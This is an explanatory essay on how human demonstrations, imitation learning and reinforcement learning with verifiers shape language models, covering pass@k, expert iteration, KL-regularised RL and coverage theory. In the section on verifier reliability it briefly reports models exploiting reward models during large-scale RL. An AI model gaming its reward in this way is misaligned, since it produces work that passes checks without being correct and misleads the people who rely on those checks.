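# Human demonstration data in AI training: a temporary start or a lasting limit

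## Where human examples enter the training of a model

Large language models first learn by imitation, when a developer trains them to reproduce text that people wrote, from web pages to worked solutions. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the developer has the model make its own attempts at tasks and makes the attempts that score well more likely. A demonstration is a record of a person doing a task, such as an essay, a solved equation, a chess game or the movements of a robot arm, that a model trains on. Researchers disagree about how demonstrations affect the finished model. Demonstrations may only start a process that then runs on trial and error, or they may permanently limit what that process can achieve. Some researchers would leave them out altogether.

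Competition mathematics is a convenient case because the answers are easy to mark. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, is an integer. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The family's largest reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, has 32 billion parameters and writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It gets 78.1% of the 2025 AIME problems right, averaged over 32 attempts at each.

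### What people supply at each stage

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, program code, mathematical web text and Wikipedia. People supply this text, though very little of it was meant for training a model. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has had no training in answering questions.

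Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, selected set of 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics and code. About 57% of that set is synthetic by the labels in the team's table, meaning that a program or another model wrote it. Most of the synthetic text still starts from human material. For one part, the team took the 7,500 training problems of a standard mathematics benchmark and had a model generate 100 similar problems from each. For others, models rewrote mathematical web pages or turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. Mid-training raised the base model's average on a group of mathematics benchmarks from 48.4 to 69.7. The team had picked the sources by testing them on benchmarks of this kind, so part of the increase reflects that selection.

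In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen example answers, which hired writers once produced. OpenAI engaged 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers for about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Olmo 3 Think used about 2.25 million examples at this stage, and models wrote the reasoning in them. The mathematics solutions came largely from QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, with up to 16 different solutions to the same problem. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it leaves people to supply the questions but not the answers.

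Preference training has also come to rely less on people. OpenAI's contractors ranked competing outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and a separate model learned from those rankings to predict what a person would prefer. Ettinger and colleagues used no human rankings for the reasoning model. They built 200,000 pairs by taking the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model of the same family, then trained Olmo to favour the former. They did this because further SFT on the strong model's answers had made Olmo worse, which they read as "approaching saturation on learning from imitation". The same answers became useful again when each was paired with a worse one.

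RL needs problems and a verifier, which is the program, proof checker, model or person that marks attempts at them. For mathematics, Olmo's verifier is a short program that tidies up the model's final answer, compares it with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. About 30,000 of Olmo's roughly 105,000 RL prompts are mathematics problems. Human work is easy to see in *DAPO* (2025), an open RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its developers gathered 17,000 problems from the web and official competition sites by scraping and manual annotation, and reworked them where necessary so that every answer was an integer. For example, they changed a problem with an answer of the form (a + √b)/c to ask for a + b + c.

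Olmo scored 66.2% on the 2025 AIME after SFT, 70.7% after preference training, 72.5% after the first round of RL and 78.1% after a longer one. The team stopped the longer round for lack of computing power while scores were still rising. The 66.2% came from imitation alone, but the model was imitating solutions from other reasoning models, so the score doesn't measure what human demonstrations can do by themselves.

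The number of examples also falls from one training stage to the next. For OLMo 2, the institute's previous model, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports 939,000 examples for SFT, 378,000 for preference training and 29,900 for RL.

### Matching the data and raising the reward

It may seem odd to call next-word prediction imitation, since nobody is showing the model how to do anything. The mathematics is the same, however. In robotics, behaviour cloning means recording what an expert did in each situation and training a system to do likewise. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats ordinary language-model training as an instance of behaviour cloning on exactly these terms. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,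 write the objective as finding the model π that maximises

sum of log π(next token | all tokens before it)

over every position in every training text. The highest possible score goes to a model whose probabilities match those of the writers. If a fifth of the people who posted a solution to some problem made the same algebra slip, the best imitator makes it a fifth of the time. SFT keeps this objective and changes the texts. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which takes a small OLMo 2 model through its later stages, mid-training and SFT both use this prediction loss, and the loss used for RL is of another kind.

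RL maximises the expected reward, which is the average score of the model's own attempts. This score doesn't depend on how a person would have solved the problem. A derivation no human would write gets full reward if the final answer is right, and so does a bad derivation that reaches the right answer by luck. Some versions of RL subtract a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a very small penalty in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and replaced the comparison model with the latest one every 400 steps. Both *DAPO* and Olmo 3 drop the penalty.

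Much current RL turns scores into updates by comparing attempts with one another. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, 16 of them in DeepSeek's case, and each attempt with reward r receives an advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

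If all 16 attempts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and r − mean is 0 for every attempt. (The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula strictly gives 0/0. In practice the advantage is treated as 0, and Olmo 3's formula avoids the 0/0 by leaving out the division.) The update then contains no information about how to solve the problem. The same is true when every attempt succeeds, but in that case the model has little left to learn.

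How often this happens depends on p, the model's chance of success on a single attempt. At p = 1%, a group of 16 contains no success about 85% of the time, and at 0.1% the figure is over 98%. *DAPO* discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding this step, after the method's other changes, raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. But *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. That is about 10 attempts at p = 10%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

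*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that when a model's chance of answering a problem correctly is below one half, discarding groups of answers that are all right or all wrong strengthens the average penalty on wrong answers more than the average reward for right ones. On hard problems, even when the model occasionally succeeds, it therefore mostly learns which wrong answers to avoid. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) offers another remedy for groups with no correct answer: it adds one the model gave earlier to the same problem, so it works only if the model has solved that problem before.

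The earlier imitation matters to RL because a model with random weights would produce gibberish and essentially never solve an AIME problem. Pretraining on human text raises p, the chance that an attempt is correct, enough that some groups contain both correct and incorrect attempts. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, began from a pretrained base model. A language model rarely gives any solution a probability of exactly zero, so RL depends in practice on the model's effective support, meaning the solutions it produces often enough to be found in a feasible number of attempts.

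### Pass@k

The usual way to probe effective support is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the figure for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the measure on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Since p is unknown, they estimated pass@k by drawing n = 200 attempts per problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that a random k of the 200 would include at least one of the c. Plugging the observed success rate into the formula above gives a biased estimate.

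If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 1%. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99^256, or about 7.6%, so its pass@256 is about 92%.

Two hypothetical models are tested on a benchmark of 100 problems. Model A has a 1% chance of solving each problem. Model B always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Model A, pass@k | Model B, pass@k |
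|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 50 | 39% | 60% |
| 92 | 60% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

Model B scores far higher than Model A with one attempt per problem, but its score doesn't improve with more attempts. Model A's score does, matching Model B's at about 92 attempts and well above it by 256. If some training process turned A into B, a user who asks each question once would see a huge improvement, but someone with a large budget and a reliable verifier would no longer get solutions to 40 of the problems. Studies of whether RL adds abilities to a base model look for this kind of crossing.

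The verifier matters when reading pass@k curves, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, even if nobody could have picked out that attempt. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions produced at least one working program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of problems. When they chose one attempt per problem by the model's confidence, without running the tests, the chosen program worked for 44.5% of problems.

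### Three meanings of "limit"

People who say that human data limits a model can mean different things. One meaning is that a model that copies people gets no better than they are. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that training a model to replicate human reasoning leaves its performance "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and keeps it from finding better ways of reasoning that people do not use.

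Good human text may also run out. Ettinger and colleagues had a pool of over 9 trillion tokens for a training mix of about 6 trillion, yet they repeated the best web text up to seven times because this worked better than using more of the mediocre text once. A shortage of good text therefore already affects which text a developer uses, well before the total runs out.

The remaining sense is an ongoing need for people to find the problems, supply the reference answers and write the verifier. This need can continue after the ceiling is gone. A model could solve competition problems better than any contestant and still depend on people to set them, so evidence that models surpass human demonstrations does not show that they no longer need human input.

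The main positions in the dispute differ chiefly over whether human data limits what a model can eventually do. On the starting-point view, demonstrations only start a process of self-improvement, which can then take the model beyond them. On the bound view, a model stays limited by the distribution of its initial training data, regardless of later RL. On the from-scratch view, human data limits any system that builds on it, so developers should leave it out from the start.

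## The view that demonstrations only start the process

People who hold this view accept that a model needs human examples at first. They argue that once it can solve some problems, its own successful attempts are better training material than more human examples, and that too much imitation can hold it back.

*DeepSeek-R1* supports this view with more than the claim that human examples cap performance. Its developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning also restrict what a model tries. Written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that went into them, so a model that copies them gets little practice at either. The developers therefore trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning and rewarded only correct answers in the required format. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They concluded that a pretrained model mainly needs hard questions, a reliable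 verifier and enough computing power, and that large-scale human annotation matters much less.

The argument is against training models to copy worked solutions, not against pretraining. DeepSeek's developers say the mathematics and code in their pretraining text helped the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Others at the laboratories also treat human data as a starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, a 2025 post from his time at OpenAI, Jason Wei called imitation "useful to bootstrap to nonzero pass rate initially". After that, he wrote, researchers generally avoid it, because a model's strengths differ from a person's and it makes the most of them by learning from its own attempts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made a similar argument when it introduced its model Kimi K2 in 2025. It said that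 pretraining makes exploration by reinforcement learning feasible, and that rewards for models' own attempts then "free them from the limits of human data". Wei's post is a short reflection and Moonshot's page promotes a product, so they are better evidence of what people at the laboratories believe than of whether those beliefs are true.

### Learning from successful attempts

Demonstrations are meant to start a loop. The model attempts each problem in a set one or more times, and a verifier marks the attempts. The developer throws away the failures and trains the model to reproduce the successes. The improved model then tries again, on the same problems or harder ones, and solves some that it couldn't solve before. Those solutions go into the training data for the next round.

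Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version expert iteration and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their "expert" was a slow program that chose each move by simulating thousands of continuations, and their "apprentice" was a neural network trained to imitate the expert's moves. They then used the network to steer the expert's search towards promising moves, which made the expert stronger, and trained the next network to imitate it.

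In tests on the board game Hex, imitating a search program roughly matched its strength, and combining imitation with search exceeded it. A network trained on the program's moves won 87 of 162 games against it. When the same kind of network guided the search, the combination beat the original program in 97% of games. With twice as many simulations but no network, the search program won only 56%. The final program learned without any human games and beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion.

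Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used a similar loop to teach a language model to reason in words. They started with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, and about 9,700 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge that came with correct answers but no explanations. For each question, they put ten worked examples in the prompt and had the model write an explanation and an answer. They then fine-tuned the model on the explanations that led to correct answers. For the next round, they used the improved model to write new explanations and trained the original GPT-J on those.

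For questions the model got wrong, the researchers also gave it the correct answer as a hint, had it write an explanation leading to that answer, and then removed the hint from the training example. With this added step, GPT-J scored 72.5%, up from 36.6% with the ten examples alone. Training on all the correct answers without explanations gave 60.0% for GPT-J and 73.0% for GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. GPT-J's improvement therefore required only ten human explanations, although people had also supplied thousands of answers.

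The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, where the score rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of the everyday questions. The workers were 74% more likely to prefer the model's explanations to human-written ones. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, and did not claim that the model reasoned at a human level.

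Fine-tuning on successful attempts may look like plain imitation, but it approximates RL. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. The gradient of the expected reward, which gives the direction to adjust the model in order to raise its average score, is

average over attempts of [reward × gradient of log π(attempt)]

where π(attempt) is the probability the model gives to that attempt. A wrong attempt has a reward of 0 and drops out. A right one contributes the same term that SFT would if a person had written it. The model is producing its own demonstrations, and the verifier decides which ones to keep.

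Newer methods also learn from failed attempts. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method of comparing attempts set out earlier, as the predominant form of RL with verifiable rewards. GRPO keeps updating the current model, whereas *STaR* returns to the original model each round. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also describes RL as a prevailing approach, but says the reasons for GRPO's success are poorly understood.

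Expert iteration is still used in formal mathematics, where a computer checks every step of a proof. For *FormalML* (2025), researchers had two existing proof-writing models generate eight candidate proofs for each of about 88,000 problems, then trained the models on correct ones. A single round substantially improved the models' results. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes another variant in which the model still makes its own attempts but gets feedback throughout each one, whereas RL typically gives one score at the end.

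### Why a small seed can be enough

Before RL begins, demonstrations only need to make success common enough that some groups of attempts contain one. With 16 attempts per problem, the chance of at least one success is the model's pass@16. If demonstrations raise the success rate per attempt from 0.01% to 1%, pass@16 rises from about 0.16% to about 15%. The model still fails 99% of its attempts, but it gets a learning signal from roughly one problem in seven instead of about one in 600.

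DeepSeek used 32 questions in each training step. The last column below applies these chances to a batch of that size, assuming every question is equally hard.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Expected questions with a success, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 26 |

With a success rate of 0.01%, the model would go about 20 steps between successes. With a rate of 1%, it would have nearly five questions to learn from in every step. If learning from those successes raises the success rate, the next ones come sooner, so a small improvement at the start can make early training much faster.

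A few initial demonstrations can quickly raise a model's success rate when the main thing it lacks is a suitable procedure. GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right, even with worked examples in its prompt. After Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned it once on its own worked solutions, including some it produced with the answer as a hint, it got 32% right.

Pretraining can also supply the initial success, and surprisingly little of it may be enough. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to copies of a model taken at different points in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Olmo 3 was trained on, RL raised the score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From roughly 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did as well on single attempts as SFT followed by RL, even though the RL-only model had no reference solutions to copy. GSM8K is easy by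 current standards, so the result doesn't show how much pretraining harder problems require.

If demonstrations only start the process, demonstrations at one level of difficulty must also lead to success at higher levels. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They generated 5,600 inequalities for a language model to prove, graded from 0 to 6 by how deeply the generator had combined known theorems. They gave the model 100 example proofs for this task, all at level 1. Then they compared expert iteration with making more attempts without retraining.

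Repeated sampling without learning proved none of the 800 inequalities at level 6. Expert iteration proved six. That is under 1%, but the model had been given no example proofs of that difficulty from this generator. It did have human help from another source, because the researchers included human-written proofs from Lean's mathematical library in the training data every round. In a separate run on the library's theorems, more than 90% of the training data was the model's own output by the ninth version, and the success rate on held-out theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6% over the run.

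### What the examples need to contain

If demonstrations only start the process, their correctness should matter less than whether they get the model to search productively. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

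Researchers applied identical reinforcement learning to two base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which began with similarly low scores. After about 30 training steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. By step 250, it solved about 60% of puzzles, while Llama solved about 30%.

To explain the gap, the researchers counted four behaviours in the models' reasoning:

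- verification, which means checking a result against the goal;
- backtracking, which means abandoning an approach that isn't working;
- subgoal setting, which means breaking the problem into smaller steps;
- backward chaining, which means working back from the target.

Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before any RL. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

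The researchers then taught the small models the behaviours they lacked. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown puzzles using chosen combinations of the four behaviours, and fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 examples of each combination. After this fine-tuning, Llama improved under RL at least as much as Qwen. When the examples contained all four behaviours, RL made backtracking and verification more frequent and the other two less frequent.

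To test whether priming helped only by making the answers longer, the researchers also primed models with empty reasoning and with meaningless filler of the same length as the real examples. Llama then finished at about 30–35%, roughly the same as without priming. In another test, they used only examples in which Claude displayed the behaviours but got the wrong answer, and Llama did as well after RL as it had with correct examples. The examples had taught Llama a way of searching, and RL then reinforced the searches that ended in a right answer.

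Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether priming on Countdown puzzles had taught something specific to the game. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the four behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. Llama then matched Qwen under RL. It showed only limited improvement when the pretraining used an equal amount of mathematical text with little sign of the behaviours.

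These results partly support the starting-point view. The priming examples couldn't have capped the model at their own accuracy, because a set with no correct answers worked as well as one with correct answers. But the results count against a stronger claim in *DeepSeek-R1* that checking and reflection seemed to "emerge organically" during RL. In the Countdown experiments, the unprimed model that improved more had shown these behaviours before training, while the one that lacked them did not develop them under the same training. Gandhi and colleagues write that RL can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts. Their experiments cover two small models and one game, so other tasks may depend on different behaviours.

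A stronger model wrote the priming examples, so they were also not human demonstrations in the ordinary sense. *SkillFactory* works without a stronger model, rearranging a model's own attempts into examples of skills such as checking and retrying, then using them for SFT before RL.

### What the view assumes

The loop depends on a reliable verifier, because it trains the model on whatever the verifier accepts. In *STaR*, the verifier checked only the final answer, and a guess on a five-option question is right about a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that many poor explanations passed this check on yes-or-no questions. They also tried making the model's attempts more random to find more correct answers, but this brought in more answers that were correct despite bad reasoning, and on addition the model's intermediate steps drifted into nonsense.

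DeepSeek's developers trained R1-Zero only on tasks that fixed rules could grade, because models had learned to exploit reward models during large-scale RL. They expect machines trained this way to surpass people, but only on tasks that "can be effectively evaluated by a verifier". Such a verifier can also replace a lot of data. *SureRoute* (2026), a paper on planning chemical synthesis, cites an earlier system in which a strong verifier made up for the lack of a large training corpus.

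The loop also needs problems of gradually increasing difficulty, so that solving the easier ones prepares the model for the harder ones. Polu and colleagues wrote 327 textbook and competition problems in Lean by hand, and their system eventually proved 100. They suspected that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. Writing a problem in Lean takes much less work than writing its proof, but a person or another model still has to do it.

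Choosing the right training problems can matter as much as having problems to train on. In *VeriFine* (2026), a study of models that reason about physical situations, a judge model picked training problems based on the trained model's failures. Compared with random selection, this raised reasoning scores by 14.6% in the first round, but only 8.1% in the second and 4.5% in the third.

Finally, the model has to succeed sometimes at the start. Zelikman and colleagues could not get the loop to work with GPT-2, an older and smaller model than GPT-J, even on addition. Hints can help with individual problems, but this failure suggests that a few worked examples are not enough when the model has too little initial ability.

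## The view that models stay bounded by their training distribution

Supporters of this view argue that fine-tuning brings out a style or skill that a model already has from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's existing solutions more common. They cite experiments for both claims and also a mathematical argument for the second.

### Fine-tuning as selection

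*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use when it answers people. If so, a few examples should be enough for this later training. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no RL. Of these examples, 750 came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow.

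Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers with those of other models on 300 test prompts. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to answers from the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The model's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, yet it could hold one, and adding 30 example conversations made it much better at this.

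A thousand examples can evidently turn a base model into a usable assistant. But the crowdworkers judged answers to everyday requests, where format and tone matter a lot, and they still preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such experiments show only that light methods work to some degree, which leaves open how much of the change is superficial.

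*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the dispute to "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the hypothesis never defines. Some critics assumed that a model with the knowledge for a task should reach its best score after very little extra training. These critics found many tasks that need a lot more training and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete.

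Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. A program that solves school mathematics problems without a pretrained model would presumably be very long. If a program that can use one is much shorter, the model must already contain most of the information the task requires. In their experiments, the program is a short script and whatever it uses to adapt the model, such as compressed training examples, a few new weights or a prompt.

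They tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. On some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. However, pretrained models typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, while models that had also been through post-training (the stages after pretraining) reached the same scores with far shorter programs. The pretrained models could therefore be adapted to do the tasks well, but post-training supplied much of the information this required.

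The measure also doesn't count how hard the program is to find. A 151-kilobyte file holds about 1.2 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 1.2 million possible files of that size. A short adaptation can still be very hard to find, and RL has the same difficulty with rare solutions.

### The reward-weighted policy

The mathematical argument starts from RL with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. For a single problem, let q(y) be the probability that the base model writes solution y, π(y) the probability that the trained model writes it, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

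average reward − β × KL(π, q)

where KL(π, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/q(y)) over the trained model's own outputs. It is 0 when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The solution is

π\*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible solutions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

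β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

Only the KL term depends on π, and its smallest value is 0, when π equals π\*.

A solution with q(y) = 0 therefore keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. All correct solutions to a problem get the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. If the base model writes a clumsy correct proof 100 times as often as an elegant one, the trained model does too.

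Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, derive the trained model's chance of a correct answer. If the base model answers correctly with probability Q, the optimum is

Qa / (1 − Q + Qa), with a = exp(1/β)

Suppose a problem has one correct solution, which the base model writes once in a million attempts, so Q is 0.000001. If the reward is 1 and β is 0.1, then a = exp(10), or about 22,026. Qa is therefore about 0.022, and the optimal success rate is 0.022/1.022, or about 2.2%. The trained model would be more than 20,000 times as likely as the base model to solve the problem.

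The formula gives the best policy but doesn't explain how training finds it. If the model makes 16 attempts each time it sees the problem, it would have to see the problem about 62,500 times, on average, to solve it once. Until then, the updates contain no information about the solution.

| Base model's chance of success | Average attempts until a success | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
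| 1 in 100 | 100 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 0.02% | 83% |
| 0 | never | 0% | 0% |

Halving the penalty raises the one-in-a-million solution's probability at the optimum from 2.2% to 99.8%, but it doesn't make the model more likely to find the solution to begin with. Updating the comparison model during training, as DeepSeek did, has a similar effect on the optimum. If training reached the optimum at β = 0.1 and then started again with that result as the new comparison model, the second optimum would be the same as that of one round at β = 0.05.

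Without the penalty, as in *DAPO* and Olmo 3, any policy that always answers correctly gets the highest possible score, even if it uses solutions the base model would never write. The objective no longer ties the model to its starting point, but sampling still does, because the model learns only from solutions it produces.

### Zero probability and rare solutions

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) centres its argument on sampling. An earlier version of the paper contains a theorem that RL cannot discover a correct solution if the base model gives it a probability of zero. The proof assumes that the probability is exactly zero and that the model trains only on its own attempts. Under those conditions, no attempt ever contains the solution and no update can make it more likely.

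Language models do not meet the first condition. They compute next-token probabilities with softmax, a function that gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so every possible text has some chance of appearing. (A developer can create real zeros by sampling only from the most likely tokens, but that is a sampling setting rather than a property of the model.) Wu and colleagues accept this objection and write that the theorem's conditions "rarely hold in practice".

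However, a model can have a positive probability of producing a solution and still be unable to solve the problem in practice. An untrained model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular 500-token proof with a probability of 10 to the power of −2,500, which is too small to count as an ability to prove the theorem. Trained models also have trouble with long solutions. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes all 20 about once in a million attempts. Ni and colleagues show that the chance of a correct solution can shrink exponentially with its length even when every token has a guaranteed minimum probability.

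The bound view therefore has to rest on effective support, which Wu and colleagues call empirical support. It consists of the correct solutions whose probability exceeds some small cutoff, such as 1 in 10,000. The earlier version of their paper also has a theorem that limits how likely one update can make a solution below the cutoff, but the limit is loose. If a solution's base probability is at most 0.0001, the model's divergence from the base is only 0.01, and the reward weighting multiplies correct answers by about 2.7, the theorem still allows the solution a probability of up to 38% after the update.

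The later version of this view relies instead on counting the questions a model can solve. In one comparison, Wu and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion parameters thousands of attempts at each question, both before and after RL. It solved 2,685 questions both times and failed to solve 607 either time. After RL, it could solve 26 new questions but no longer solved 86 that it had solved before. Every model they compared lost more questions in total than it gained.

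Training may still teach a model to solve a question that it never solves in such a test. After 8,192 failures, its success rate on the question could still be as high as about 0.037% (95% confidence bound). At that rate, about one in 170 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, so the model would have something to learn from if training repeated the question often enough.

The 86 lost questions are also hard to reconcile with the reward-weighting formula. Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal update raises the probability of every correct solution or leaves it unchanged, so pass@k cannot fall for any k. The losses must come from something the formula leaves out, such as learning from a limited number of attempts, or an update on one problem changing the model's answers to another. The formula still supports the claim that RL does not find solutions that start at zero probability.

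The later version also corrects a claim that RL always makes a model's output less varied. If a model gives one of two answers and is right 10% of the time, raising this to 50% makes its answers more varied, because it gives both equally often. Variety starts to fall only when the model is right more than half the time.

### The cost of poor coverage

If no response has a probability of exactly zero, the remaining question is how much a low starting probability hinders training. Theorists study this through coverage, which is how much probability a model gives to good responses.

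*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses Best-of-N, a procedure that draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It looks at how often a response from the training data is at least N times as likely in the data as in the model's output. Suppose a proof makes up 1 in 10 of the data's answers to a question but only 1 in 10,000 of the model's. The ratio is 1,000, so the model counts as missing the proof when N is 100 but not when N is 10,000.

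"The Coverage Principle" proves that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. For RL methods such as GRPO, it states only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". The paper also assumes that the training data contains good responses to the task at a reasonable rate, on the grounds that there is little hope for coverage otherwise. Its main theorems concern how well next-token prediction passes the data's coverage on to the model. They explain why pretraining is such a good start for RL, but they cannot show what happens when the data doesn't cover the task.

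In an experiment on reasoning about graphs, the model's divergence from the data kept falling as training went on, but its coverage sometimes got worse. A developer who judged base models only by how well they predict text could therefore pick a worse starting point for RL.

The most direct result for RL itself comes from *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025). The paper counts separately how many reward evaluations an algorithm uses and how many responses it samples from the model. It measures coverage as the largest ratio of the best policy's probability of giving a response to the base model's probability of giving the same response. A high ratio means that the base model rarely produces some response that the best policy relies on.

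An existing algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative responses needs a number of rewards that doesn't depend on the base model's coverage. But Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples, and with it the running time, must grow at least in proportion to the coverage ratio, up to a ceiling of roughly exp(maximum reward/β). When coverage is poor, such an algorithm could learn from relatively few calls to the verifier, but would need an enormous amount of computation to find responses worth checking.

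The result concerns how much computation the algorithm needs. It holds when the algorithm can access the model only by sampling from it, and when the model is simple, comparable to a language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. Foster and colleagues call this simple model a starting point for understanding full networks.

They also show that an algorithm can need less computation if it explores one step at a time. Under further assumptions about the model, the amount depends on the model's coverage of each token rather than its coverage of whole solutions. In the 20-step problem, for example, if a verifier could check every step and the model could retry a failed step without starting over, it would need about 2 attempts per step, or 40 in all, compared with about a million attempts at the complete solution. Few tasks have a verifier that can do this, but where one exists,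 a model can easily build a solution step by step even if it would very rarely produce the whole solution in one attempt.

### Reasoning outside the training data

The theorems leave open how models behave on problems unlike those in their training data. This is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders don't know what was in the data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, therefore trained small models from scratch on an artificial task. (Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.)

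The task uses two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step.

Zhao and colleagues' models got the whole chain right every time on combinations they had trained on. The team then trained models on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth. These models got only 0.01% of the chains right, even though they had practised both operations. They got none right when the test included an operation missing from the training data. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

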